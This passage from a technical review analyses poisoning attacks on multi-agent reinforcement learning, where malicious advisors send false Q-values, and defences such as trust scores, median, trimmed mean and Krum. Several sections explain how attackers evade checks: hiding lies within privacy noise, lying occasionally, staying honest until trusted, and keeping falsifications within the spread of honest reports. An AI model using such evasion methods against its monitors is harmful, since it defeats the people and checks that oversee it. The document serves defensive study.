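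With b = 1 and p = 1%, the new threshold is 0.5 + 4.6 = 5.1. The attacker can now report 4.9 for the goal and 13.1 for the wall. Both numbers pass, and an advisee that believed them would walk into the wall.

Stronger privacy makes this worse. Halving the privacy parameter ε doubles b, which in this example raises the threshold from 5.1 to 9.7.

A malicious advisor doesn't have to add the noise that an honest one would. Advisors draw their noise in private, so the advisee cannot check whether a strange value came from chance or was falsified. An attacker on the link has a similar advantage, because it can add its own error to a value that is already noisy.

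Hossain and La (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, made this argument for agents that share Q-values and illustrated it by adding noise to 100 random values. A fixed threshold flagged many of the honest noisy values, and widening it removed the false alarms. Their attack could then increase the overall error without increasing the number of flagged values. Cruder attacks, such as shuffling an advisor's Q-values and adding errors about as large as the biggest reward, would be easier to catch.

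Noise hides an attacker less well from a detector that keeps past reports. Honest Laplace noise averages out over repeated reports, but a constant bias does not. With b = 1, the average noise in 25 reports will usually lie within about 0.6 of zero. To reverse the order of the two actions at B with errors of equal size, an attacker has to shift each value by more than 1, which would show up in that average.

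This remedy requires many reports about the same entry, and the advisee may not get them before the poisoned advice does damage. Honest Q-values also change during learning, so an old average may be a poor reference. An attacker can make detection harder by lying only occasionally.

### The measured damage in a 10 × 10 grid

Hossain and La tested their attack in a pursuit game. In the medium-sized version, ten agents looked for a goal in a 10 × 10 grid with three obstacles, and an episode ended when the first agent arrived. The agents exchanged noisy Q-values with a privacy parameter of 1. The results are averages over ten runs, and the step counts are from after 5,000 episodes.

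| Malicious agents | Average steps to goal | Episodes to reach the best reward | Episodes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.52 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.33 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.36 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

Steps to goal rose by about 51% with two attackers and 64% with four. Convergence was 1.18 and 1.38 times slower, respectively, by Hossain and La's figures. The first two attackers added 3.8 steps and the next two only about one more, so halving the number of attackers from four to two would not have halved the increase in steps.

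Advice could do this much damage with a weight of only 10%, against 90% for the advisee's own value, because the advisee wrote the mixture into its table every time it received advice. If advice arrives at every visit and the learning rate is 0.1, as it was here, even the entry for an action the agent takes every time settles about 47% of the way from its true value to the advisors' average. The entry for an action the agent never takes moves all the way to that average. A small weight therefore limits the effect of one message much more than the effect of repeated messages.

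The convergence figures are hard to reconcile with the step counts. Hossain and La define convergence by the distance between the agents' Q-values and the optimal ones. If all three groups reached the optimal values before episode 3,300, they should all have been taking equally good routes by episode 5,000. The step counts may be averages over the whole of training, including the slow early episodes. In that case they measure a delay in learning and are weak evidence about the final policy. To judge that policy, a designer would need the number of steps in the last episodes, with exploration and advice switched off.

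The experiment is also a weak test of evasion. Hossain and La list detection thresholds of 100 without noise and 100,000 with it, but their method keeps every shared Q-value within the range of the rewards, from −1.5 to 10. Two such values cannot differ by more than 11.5, so neither threshold could reject anything. The results show how false values within the permitted range can affect the learners, but not whether the attack could get past a well-chosen threshold.

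All the reported runs used the same privacy setting, so they can't be used to tell how much of the damage the noise made possible. The results also don't include agents learning alone. The attacked agents clearly did worse than agents with honest advice, but they may still have done better than agents with none, in which case the poisoned advice would not count as negative transfer.

### How an attacker could get what it needs

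The assumed knowledge differs so much between these attacks that their damage figures are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Assumed knowledge | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Figura and colleagues | The shared state, everyone's actions and its own reward | Every member has this |
| Ma and colleagues | One agent's data and model, and the shared policy | Anyone who fully controls one device has this |
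| Fang and colleagues, less informed | The malicious agents' updates and the combining rule | Plausible if the software is public or someone leaks the rule |
| Fang and colleagues, fully informed | Every agent's update | Requires access to the server or to all its incoming links |
| Hossain and La | The task, the noise settings, and the advisee's state and Q-values | Mostly plausible, but the Q-values are hard to get |
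| Rakhsha and colleagues | The rewards and the effects of every action | Plausible for a public simulator, much less so for a physical system |

Hossain and La assume that the privacy parameter and the type of noise are public, which is reasonable, since users need them to judge their protection. The advisee also has to reveal its state to get relevant advice, but the request does not have to include its current Q-values. In a system where every agent can also act as an advisor, the attacker could ask the advisee for advice and get a noisy version of these values. An attacker working from those estimates would probably do less damage than the one in the experiment.

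Limiting access protects the system better than hiding its rules. Every honest member runs the software, so an attacker that takes over one device can probably read the thresholds, the noise settings and any rule the agents themselves use to combine advice. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows all of these and to protect the data that changes during training, such as honest agents' Q-values and updates.

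For ten delivery robots with a single owner, for example, a threat statement might read as follows:

- **Source:** The attacker controls up to two robots. Signed messages prevent it from altering what the others send, though it may block or delay messages.
- **Knowledge:** It knows all the software and settings, but it sees only the messages that its two robots send and receive.
- **Capability:** It can send any values within the permitted range, lie differently to different robots and begin at any point in training.
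- **Position:** It may choose the two robots that the others consult most.
- **Aim:** It wants either to slow deliveries overall or to keep the other robots away from one corridor.
- **Detection:** It avoids reports that would fail a threshold check, and it can behave honestly for long periods.

If the robots belonged to ten different companies, any of the owners could be the attacker. A limit of two would be harder to justify, because several companies might gain from slowing a rival's deliveries, and some of them might cooperate.

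## Choosing whom to ask and whom to believe

An agent with several advisors can record what happens when it follows each one's advice, and consult the good advisors more often. Rules such as the median or the trimmed mean instead limit the influence of extreme reports, regardless of who sends them. A track record takes time to build, and a malicious advisor can give good advice until it has a good record, then start giving bad advice.

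### Picking an advisor by reward

An agent can treat choosing an advisor as a multi-armed bandit problem in which each advisor is an arm. It has to try each advisor often enough to learn how useful that advisor is, but every question it asks a bad one hurts its performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) studies agents that share recommendations about ordinary bandits. Honest agents recommend the option that looks best to them, while malicious agents can recommend any option.

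In *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning*, Ye and colleagues (2020) aim to reduce the influence of malicious agents on reinforcement learners without having to identify those agents. Their method uses differential privacy, adding Laplace noise to the rewards before a student uses them to choose its teachers.

The survey *More Than Privacy* (2020) describes this step as an exponential mechanism, which picks at random but favors options with higher scores. In its standard form, the chance of asking advisor j is

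$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon W_j / 2\Delta}}{\sum_k e^{\varepsilon W_k / 2\Delta}}$$

where $W_j$ is the advisor's reward score and ε is the privacy parameter. Δ is the sensitivity, which *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as the most that changing one record can alter the result.

Suppose three honest advisors have scores of 0.8, a malicious one has a score of 0, and Δ is 1. A student choosing uniformly at random would ask the malicious advisor 25% of the time.

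| ε | Chance of asking the malicious advisor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.3% |
| 1 | 18.3% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

Here the student uses the reward scores to avoid the malicious advisor, and the noise makes those scores less effective. But the noise helps when a score is false. If the malicious advisor falsely raises its score to 0.81, a student that always picks the highest score asks nobody else. With ε = 1, the student sends it only 25.1% of the questions.

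According to *More Than Privacy*, the method earned more reward and converged faster than broadcasting requests to all neighbors when malicious agents were present. It also used fewer messages, because agents stop communicating once they have used up their privacy budget. Broadcasting is an easy baseline to beat, since it does nothing to avoid bad advisors. The malicious agent in the survey's example, a robot among rubbish collectors, also gives false advice every time, which should earn it a very poor record. (BRNES, a later framework, limits exposure by changing which neighbors an agent may ask.)

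### What the noise does and doesn't guarantee

According to *More Than Privacy*, differential privacy ensures that one malicious agent has little impact on the others. That holds only if everything the agent contributes counts as a single record. If each reward is a separate record, differential privacy offers no protection against an agent that sends many false ones, since a hundred of them at ε = 0.1 can change the probability of a choice by a factor of up to 22,000.

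The guarantee also limits the influence of good advisors as much as that of bad ones. It covers only the choice of advisor, so a student that picks a malicious advisor still receives false advice.

Hossain and La argue that designers of differentially private advising have overlooked how attackers can exploit the noise. Their attack hid false Q-values among noisy messages, so the damage they measured does not carry over directly to noisy selection scores, but these scores have a similar weakness. Suppose each score is an average of 50 rewards between 0 and 1, so one reward can change it by at most 0.02. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise then has a scale of 0.04. An advisor whose advice lowers the reward by 0.2 points per episode will outscore an honest rival in about 1% of noisy comparisons, while one whose advice lowers it by 0.03 will do so in about 32%.

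A strategic attacker would therefore do a little harm at a time, which also limits the damage if the rewards reflect all of it. The rewards may not reflect all of it if the advisors report them, and *More Than Privacy* describes the selection as based on a reward history that neighbors provide. A malicious advisor could then falsely claim high rewards, so a student should use only rewards it has received itself.

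### How Peer Learning scores its advisors

In *Peer Learning*, Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023) use such first-hand results. Their agents start as beginners, each in its own copy of the same task. At every step, an agent describes its state to its peers and gets a recommended action from each. It adds its own choice to the list and picks an action at random, favoring those from peers with high scores.

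The agent then takes that action and stores the result in its replay buffer, along with the name of the peer that recommended it. Advice therefore affects the policy only through the agent's own experience.

Each peer's score combines three measures with equal weight. The simplest is the agent's own Q-value for the recommended action, regardless of who recommended it. The agent also keeps a trust value for each peer, which it updates after following that peer's advice:

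$$v \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here r is the reward that followed and Q(s′, a′) is the agent's estimate for its own next action. The remaining measure uses the same update but pools the whole group's results into one shared ranking. Pooling spreads warnings quickly, but a malicious peer able to add false records to the shared data could improve its own ranking.

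In the main experiments, the update also subtracts Q(s, a) for the action the agent itself would have taken. This helps in the four-by-four grid, where sound advice at S leads to a total of 1.8, while false advice at B to walk into the wall leads to 8 only because B is next to the goal. The false advice scores higher without the subtraction, but an agent that subtracts and already knows the best moves gives the sound advice 0 and the false advice −2.

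Derstroff and colleagues tested groups of four honest peers on four simulated robots that learn to move. They also used a square room where the agent starts in the center and must reach a random place on the border. The table gives average reward over training. "Random choice" means agents received the same kind of suggestions but picked among them without using scores.

| Task | Peer Learning | Random choice | Learning alone |
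|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,014 | 9,129 | 9,270 |
| Walker2d | 2,160 | 1,970 | 1,558 |
| Ant | 2,459 | 2,109 | 2,694 |
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,483 | 2,059 |
| Room, 21 × 21 | 72 | 68 | 46 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 58 | 69 | 32 |

Both kinds of advice helped in the rooms, but scoring the peers made little consistent difference. Averaged over the robot tasks on a scale from 0 to 100, agents scored 59.7 when learning alone, 65.0 when choosing peers at random, and 67.1 when using all three measures with the subtraction. Most of the benefit seems to come from trying varied suggestions. LeCTR, which learns when to advise, scored only 15 and 5 in the two rooms.

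Scoring peers should matter more when some of them give bad advice. In one test, an adversarial peer always recommended moving away from the goal. Following its advice brought no immediate penalty, because the agents earned a reward only on reaching the goal. Scoring substantially improved the group's performance, and the learners still did better than an agent training alone. Derstroff and colleagues conclude that an adversarial agent cannot harm Peer Learning, but a test with one attacker that always gives bad advice is too little evidence for that claim.

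Another group contained two learners, a trained expert that had stopped learning, and an untrained agent that never learned. The learners soon favored the expert and avoided the untrained agent. They also switched to another peer when it overtook the expert. The evidence for both tests consists of learning curves and counts of accepted advice, so there are no reward figures for these peers to compare with those in the table.

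### A separate value for each advisor in each state

An advisor may be good in some states and useless in others, which a single score per advisor cannot show. *Two-level Q-learning* (Li, Wei and Kudenko, 2019) therefore uses two tables. The lower table holds ordinary Q-values for actions. The upper table holds a value for each advisor in each state, and includes the learner as one of its own advisors.

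The learner usually follows the advisor it values most in the current state, but sometimes picks one at random. After the move, it updates the action's Q-value in the lower table as in ordinary Q-learning. It then assigns this new Q-value to every advisor that recommended the action, and sets its own entry to the highest Q-value in that state.

This last step limits an advisor's influence. An advisor whose recommendation stays the same can never have a higher value than the learner, because both values come from the same row of the lower table. Advisors therefore matter mainly when values are tied, as they are at the start, and when the learner explores.

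The first test was a 30 × 10 maze with three areas and three experts. Each expert took the best action 90% of the time in one area and moved at random elsewhere. The learner was not told which expert was reliable in which area. It had 20 recorded demonstrations from each expert, and any move had a 10% chance of failing. Over 100 trials, the learner started better and earned more reward than both an ordinary Q-learner and CHAT, an earlier method that estimates confidence in demonstrations. Performance improved as Li and colleagues added experts, even though the extra demonstrations also added contradictions.

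Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues identified two weaknesses in two-level Q-learning. The method calculates an advisor's value on the assumption that the learner will take over after one move. A beginner plays badly from then on, so a good advisor may look no better than a poor one. The learner also starts with no information about the advisors, so it may need many random choices to find the best.

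Their multi-agent version estimates what would happen if the learner kept following the same advisor. Leaving out the other agents' actions, the update is

$$H(s,j) \leftarrow H(s,j) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma H(s',j) - H(s,j)\right)$$

where H(s, j) is the value of following advisor j from state s onward. Suppose two advisors on the small grid both recommend moving east from A. At B, one sends the learner into the goal and the other sends it into the wall forever. Two-level Q-learning gives both the same value at A, since they recommend the same action. The multi-agent version gives them values of 8 and −10 once learning has settled.

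This version adds a vote for the early period. An action's score is the highest value among the advisors that recommend it, plus the sum of its other supporters' values divided by the number of visits to the state. If two advisors, each with a value of 4, recommend west and one with a value of 6 recommends east, west wins 8 to 6 on the first visit, but east wins 6 to 5 on the fourth. A malicious majority can therefore win the early votes in each new state.

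The formula also has a problem with negative values, which are common in tasks that penalize every move. If two advisors worth −5 each agree and a third worth −8 disagrees, the vote on the first visit is −10 against −8, and the worst advisor wins. Shifting all values above zero would avoid this.

The learner relies on its advisors less and less until it stops consulting them, which gives it a chance to recover from bad advice. But the theory assumes advisors never change, so it doesn't cover an advisor that turns malicious halfway through. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman's *Should I Trust You?* describes learning from several potentially unreliable sources as an open question.

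### Reducing the weight of suspect messages

An agent can also judge a message by its content. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a message that a target is at a certain place. An agent that has just searched there and found nothing has good reason to doubt the message.

Their method, ADMAC, is for teams whose messages an attacker may alter on the way. The agent works out a preference for each possible action from its own observations. It then adds the preferences that each message suggests, multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1:

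$$v = v_{own} + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

The softmax formula turns the totals into probabilities. If an agent prefers east to west by 1 point, it has a 73% chance of choosing east. A false message that favors west by 3 points cuts that chance to 12% at full weight, but only to 67% at a weight of 0.1.

A neural network estimates the weights. To train it, Yu and colleagues took a team that had finished learning and replaced a third of its messages with random ones and another third with messages designed to mislead. They labelled a message reliable if it favored the action the agent would probably have chosen without interference, so an honest message could be labelled unreliable if it favored a different action.

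ADMAC was tested with teams of five agents searching for food, reaching a fixed prey and hunting for treasure. It was more robust than the three alternatives under four types of attack. One alternative trained agents under attack, and another looked for a consensus among random subsets of messages.

These results apply mainly to trained teams. An agent that is still learning can't reliably identify the best action, which it would need to label messages, and it may never have visited the state a message describes. Lei's approach is better suited to such agents. A neural network learns how much weight to give each neighbor's advice while the student learns the task, and the student updates this network after each reward.

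### Two cases that defeat a good track record

An advisor can be honest until the learner trusts it and then start to lie. A plain average of past rewards reflects this change slowly, as it did when a reused policy stopped working, so the score should give recent results more weight. Suppose an advisor has a score of 1 and its advice starts to earn 0, while a rival's advice always earns 0.8. If each new result has a weight of 10%, the advisor's score falls below the rival's after three lies.

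Peer Learning sets this weight, α, at 99%, so a single bad result nearly wipes out a peer's trust value, and a single good result restores it just as fast. An attacker that lies once in ten steps would have a good trust value most of the time. (If the agent updates the scores with records from its replay buffer, the latest update may also concern old advice.) One remedy would be to keep a fast score and a slow one for each advisor and use the lower of the two. The fast score would reveal a sudden change, and the slow one occasional lies.

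The other hard case is advice whose harm appears much later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 points that comes 20 moves after the advice counts as only about 1.2 points when the advice is given. A beginner may not detect even that, because it has not yet learned where the path leads. Blame can also fall on the wrong advisor. If a liar leads the agent into a dead end and an honest advisor then recommends the least bad move, scoring advisors by immediate reward penalizes the honest one.

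The table applies both cases to the methods above, and most of its entries are inferences from the update rules. Peer Learning's adversary gave advice that did no immediate harm, so that experiment comes the closest of these to testing delayed harm.

| Method | Honest until trusted | Harm that appears late |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores with noise | The old record attracts questions until enough bad rewards build up | Missed if it is smaller than the noise or comes after scoring |
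| Peer Learning | Trust falls and recovers almost at once | Detected once the agent's own Q-values reflect it |
| Two-level Q-learning | The advisor can betray the learner about once per state | Detected through the learner's Q-values, but late |
| Multi-agent version | The value falls gradually, at the learning rate | Included in the advisor's value, one step further back with each update |
| ADMAC | The sender has no score to build up | Detected only if the trained policy already avoids it |

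Two-level Q-learning handles the first case fairly well on a small grid, which has few states in which to lie, but in a large world an attacker has a new chance to lie in almost every state. The multi-agent version handles the second case best in principle, but only if the learner follows the same advisor long enough to see the result. A designer can arrange this by occasionally letting one advisor guide a whole episode and scoring that advisor on the total reward, as policy reuse does with old policies. These trials take up whole episodes, and they should be run in a simulator if mistakes could damage equipment.

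No score based on training rewards can detect harm that never occurs in training. An advisor might teach a robot to behave badly only when a corridor is blocked, and the corridor may stay clear until after deployment.

### Undoing what a bad advisor taught

Blocking a malicious advisor does not remove the false Q-values it has already supplied. They stay in the table until the learner's own experience corrects them, which takes longest for false warnings. If the learner has copied false values and then advised others, honest agents will keep spreading them. In neural networks, deleting a false record from the replay buffer does not reverse the training that has already used it.

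An adversary in Peer Learning cannot falsify the rewards an agent receives, but it can lead the agent to spend its time in useless parts of the room. The records in the replay buffer are then correct but biased, because they include too little experience of the route to the goal.

Peer Learning records which advisor recommended each action, so a designer can at least find the experience that a poisoned advisor affected. The designer can then delete it and restart from a copy of the network saved before that advisor became active. This requires knowing when the poisoned advice began, which is difficult if the advisor was honest at first.

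Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, repair the policy after training instead. In their attack, someone changes the training environment itself, for example by altering the friction of a surface, so that the agent learns the policy the attacker wants. The repair has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** During training, several agents help a server learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each agent adjusts the model to its own environment and reports the remaining error. The server then improves the model so that a small amount of data is enough to adapt it.
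2. **Diagnosis.** Before deployment, the poisoned agent downloads the model and adapts it using a few episodes in the real environment.
3. **Recovery.** The agent uses the adapted model to imagine the results of its actions, and it corrects its policy accordingly.

The main test used ten agents on a 5 × 5 grid with hills, where the attacker changed the heights to make some moves more likely to fail. Two real episodes were enough for a poisoned agent to recover.

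| Agents poisoned in training | Shared model that learns to adapt | Shared model from plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Recovered | Recovered |
| 5 of 10 | Recovered | Somewhat worse |
| 10 of 10 | Recovered, slightly less well | Failed |

An agent that built its model without shared knowledge failed to recover even when it was the only one poisoned. Agents using the shared model could recover when all ten had been poisoned, because the server treated each altered environment as a separate example of how environments can vary. The method also worked in Cart-Pole, where the attacker changed the length of the pole.

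These results do not show that the method can repair damage from poisoned advice, because Xu and colleagues assume that the server is secure and that the agents can trust the knowledge it sends them. Their agents accurately report what happened in a corrupted environment, whereas a malicious agent could send the server false errors. The method also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, on which the imagined results depend.

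Part of the approach should still help a learner whose Q-values are false but whose own observations are sound. On the four-by-four grid, an agent that has recorded the result of every move it has made can discard its Q-table and calculate a new one without taking another step. A false value of −100 for moving from B into the goal would return to 10, because the agent's record shows the reward. The agent must leave out records from other agents, and it can't correct values for moves it has never tried.

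## Combining several pieces of advice

An agent that asks several advisors about the same state has to combine their answers into one. Most rules for doing this come from distributed machine learning, where a server combines updates from many machines. These rules work from the first message, but only if the honest reports outnumber the false ones and are reasonably similar to each other.

### One choice under five rules

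Suppose an agent can go Left or Right, and its own Q-values are 2 for Left and 5 for Right. Three honest advisors report the same values. Two dishonest advisors report 10 for Left and 0 for Right.

The *mean* of the five reports is 5.2 for Left and 3.0 for Right, so an agent that adopts it switches to Left. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious participant who knows the other reports can force any weighted average, including the mean, to any value it chooses.

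The *median* is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the middle two if the number of reports is even. The agent takes it separately for each action. The sorted reports are 2, 2, 2, 10, 10 for Left and 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 for Right, so the medians are 2 and 5 and the agent still goes Right. Bigger lies would not change either median. As long as fewer than half the reports are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.

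The *trimmed mean*, defined in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), removes the same fraction of values from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. Removing one value from each end leaves 2, 2 and 10 for Left, and 0, 5 and 5 for Right. The averages are 4.7 and 3.3, so the agent goes Left. Removing two from each end leaves only the median. The designer should therefore trim at least as many values from each end as there are liars, but usually has to guess that number.

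*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one whole report instead of mixing several. It treats each report as a point in space. With n reports and an assumed f liars, it scores report i by its squared distances to the n − f − 2 reports nearest to it, and it picks the report with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \text{ near } i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Krum leaves out the distant reports because two liars could otherwise cooperate to get a false report chosen. In the example, one liar could send 34 for Left and −15 for Right while the other sends 10 and 0. The mean of all five reports would then be 10 and 0, and the second liar would succeed because the report at the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances. Krum ignores the distant report and picks an honest one.

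But Krum can fail against the simpler lie in the original example. With five reports and two assumed liars, it compares each report only with its nearest neighbor. The two false reports are identical, so they score 0, the same as the honest ones, and Krum may pick a false report or an honest one. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires more than 2f + 2 reports, or at least seven for two liars. With five honest advisors and two liars, each honest report scores 0 and each false one scores 178.

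One variant picks the medoid, usually defined as the report with the smallest total of unsquared distances to all the others. With that definition, it picks an honest report in the collusion example. Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft medoid Based Aggregation*, apply the medoid to networked agents that share parameters. Another variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the reports with the best Krum scores. Many practitioners prefer it to Krum, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust.

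Finally, the agent can *blend* the combined advice with its own value, giving its own value a weight of w:

$$Q_{new} = w\,Q_{own} + (1-w)\,Q_{advice}$$

With w = 0.85 and the mean as the advice, the result is 2.48 for Left and 4.70 for Right.

| Rule | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | 3.0 | Left |
| Median | 2 | 5 | Right |
| Trimmed mean, one removed from each end | 4.7 | 3.3 | Left |
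| Trimmed mean, two removed from each end | 2 | 5 | Right |
| Krum, assuming two liars | 2 or 10 | 5 or 0 | Either |
| One blend with the mean, w = 0.85 | 2.48 | 4.70 | Right |

### Repeating the blend

The blend looks safe in the table because the agent has used it only once. BRNES, for instance, uses a blend of this kind, and an agent may receive advice about the same state many times. If each blend overwrites the stored values and the agent learns nothing in between, the gap between Right and Left after k blends is

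$$-2.2 + 5.2 \times 0.85^{k}$$

After five blends, the agent's values are 3.78 for Left and 3.89 for Right. The sixth blend changes them to 3.99 and 3.75, so the agent turns Left. A weight of 0.95 only delays the switch until the seventeenth blend.

A beginner whose own values are both zero goes the wrong way at once, because the first blend gives 0.78 for Left and 0.45 for Right. Raising w doesn't help, since it shrinks both numbers by the same factor.

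Blending with the median instead of the mean solves both problems in this example. The experienced agent stays at 2 and 5 however often it blends, and the beginner gets 0.30 and 0.75 and goes Right. The agent can also keep its own estimate separate and use the blend only for the current decision. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) does something similar with simpler learners, leaving the previous combined estimate out of each new one. The liars' bias then doesn't build up, and it shrinks as the agents' own averages become more accurate.

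### Lies that fit in with the honest reports

The filters work well against large, obvious lies. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), seven honest agents and two malicious ones learned to estimate how good each state was. The malicious agents sent their true parameters with the signs reversed. Learning failed when agents combined the parameters they received using a mean, but succeeded when they used a trimmed mean. The amount of trimming was set to match the true number of malicious agents, which a real operator wouldn't know.

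Small falsifications are harder to filter out than large ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that malicious machines could defeat both Krum and the trimmed mean by making small changes to many parameters, all within the normal spread of honest updates. The malicious machines did not need to see the honest machines' data, because they could estimate the spread from their own.

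Trimming does little to reduce the error from a false report in a small group. Suppose an agent combines four reports, and the false one is two standard deviations above the honest average. The mean is then half a standard deviation too high. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom values will usually drop the false report, but it also drops the lowest honest report and averages the two higher ones. If honest reports follow a normal distribution, the result is still about 0.41 standard deviations too high on average, so trimming has removed less than a fifth of the error. Trimming does limit the damage, because even an enormous false value can't raise the average error above about 0.42 standard deviations, while the error of the mean has no limit.

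Cross-checking can help if the attacker alters messages on the links between agents. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent passes on what its neighbors sent it, so the same message arrives by several routes and the receiver can compare the copies. This exposes altered messages, but not an advisor that sends everyone the same false advice.

### A poisoning attack on four agents

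Lei tested small lies directly on reinforcement learners, with the attacker inside the group. The malicious agent learns the task alongside the others and uses the advice it receives to keep its lies within the range of disagreement among honest agents.

The agents share Q-values while they train their neural networks. After each move, an agent asks the others how good the actions in its new state are, and uses the mean of the answers in its update target:

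$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Q_j(s',a)$$

The reward r is still the agent's own, but the estimate of everything that follows now depends on the group. The attack has three steps:

1. The malicious agent compares the advice it receives with its own Q-values and estimates their standard deviation, σ.
2. When another agent asks for advice, it works out its honest answer, $Q_m$.
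3. It sends $Q_m + \beta\sigma$, where β is between −2 and 2.

Lei argues that these values have a 95% probability of looking honest, because about 95% of values in a normal distribution fall within two standard deviations of the average. This slightly overstates how honest they look, since a value at the edge of that range is still unusual.

An error can also grow as agents pass it on, because each honest agent later reports its own distorted values to the others. With four agents and Lei's discount factor of 0.85, a constant overstatement of 1 point by one agent could eventually raise everyone's estimates by about 1.4 points in a task that never ends. If agents overestimate what follows each move by the same amount, the ranking of two moves that continue the task doesn't change. But nothing follows a move that finishes the task, so its value isn't inflated, and finishing can start to look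 worse than carrying on.

The cleaning task was a grid world with 80 piles of rubbish and 45 obstacles. Agents earned 10 points per pile and lost 2 for hitting an obstacle. In the routing task, they had to find a single destination worth 20 points. Both tasks used four agents, one of them malicious, and had a small and a large version. In the traffic task, agents controlled the lights at four or six intersections in SUMO, a road simulator.

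Lei compared the attack with two cruder ones, one that added random noise to the agents' observations and one that reversed the sign of their rewards. The table shows the damage relative to training without an attack, measured as the percentage of extra steps for cleaning and routing and the percentage of reward lost for traffic. The traffic rows are therefore not comparable with the others.

| Task | Noisy observations | Reversed rewards | False advice, mean | False advice, Krum | False advice, trimmed mean |
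|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, small | 24.73 | 27.41 | 57.40 | 154.33 | 197.75 |
| Cleaning, large | 27.19 | 13.27 | 58.76 | 108.92 | 52.86 |
| Routing, small | 29.38 | 109.18 | 148.59 | 142.78 | 88.43 |
| Routing, large | 3.86 | 38.05 | 91.16 | 73.50 | 86.80 |
| Traffic, small | 10.48 | 5.47 | 22.19 | 17.72 | 18.53 |
| Traffic, large | 1.90 | 9.20 | 24.12 | 8.01 | 10.29 |

False advice did more damage than either of the cruder attacks in all six settings. Lei also concludes that Krum and the trimmed mean do not reduce the damage and can strengthen the attack by discarding honest advice.

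The figures support only part of that conclusion. Neither filter came close to removing the damage in cleaning or routing, so both failed as complete defences, but they did not generally make things worse. Damage was lower with a filter than with the plain mean in 9 of 12 comparisons and higher in the other 3, all in the cleaning task. The trimmed mean more than tripled the damage in the small cleaning world. Elsewhere, the benefit ranged from almost nothing (Krum in the small routing world) to a two-thirds reduction (Krum in the large traffic network).

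The cause of the three increases is also uncertain. Lei reports no runs with a filter but no attacker, so part of the extra damage could come from filtering honest advice. This effect could be large in the cleaning task, where agents in different parts of the grid may have learned very different things. Lei also doesn't report how much the percentages varied between runs. Lei describes them as the initial decline in performance, but says the 58.76% for the large cleaning world comes from the stable stage of training.

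Both filters have difficulty with only four agents. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum covers one liar only if there are at least five reports. Lei describes a slightly different version of Krum, close to one that *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves robust whenever liars are in the minority. With one liar among four agents, the paper's guarantee limits the error to three times the typical spread of the honest reports. A lie of two standard deviations falls within that limit, so the guarantee offers little protection against this attack.

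With four reports, removing the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest gives the same result as the median. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested both rules with four participants training a shared model of engine wear. When two of the four colluded, both rules failed as completely as having no defence. Krum withstood the attack. However, if Krum assumes one liar among four, it compares each report with only the closest one, so two identical false reports would have had perfect scores.

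In Lei's further tests in the cleaning task, a single liar did less damage in larger groups, with a clear drop once there were more than four agents. In a group of ten, one liar increased the number of steps by about 11%, and five increased it by over 60%. A designer who has the choice should therefore collect more independent reports before relying on a more elaborate filter.

### When honest advisors disagree

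Outlier filters treat unusual reports as probably false, but early in training an unusual report may come from the only agent that has learned something. Suppose one advisor in the four-by-four grid has already moved east from B into the goal and reports 10 for that move, while four other honest advisors have never tried it and still report 0. The mean is 2, which is at least closer to 10 than the 0 returned by the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, all of which lose the first advisor's information.

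The problem should shrink as the agents gain experience. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) analyzes a form of Q-learning in which honest messages cluster around the same value once every agent has tried every action in every state often enough. A designer can reduce the early disagreement by letting advisors leave an entry blank if they have never tried the action. Rarely tried actions would then have fewer honest reports to counter a liar's, so the advisee should treat an entry with only one or two reports as a suggestion to explore.

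Agents with different goals or surroundings may never agree, however long they train. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* illustrates the problem with an odd number of honest machines, where about half report 1 and the rest report −1. The true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum must return 1 or −1, ignoring nearly half the group.

The same work measured the effect on a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits. In the first test, 20 honest machines trained on unbalanced data, with some digits much rarer than others. In the second, five of 25 machines were malicious and copied one honest machine exactly. These "mimic" attackers never send an implausible value because they only repeat an honest machine's reports.

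| Rule | No attacker, similar data | No attacker, different data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

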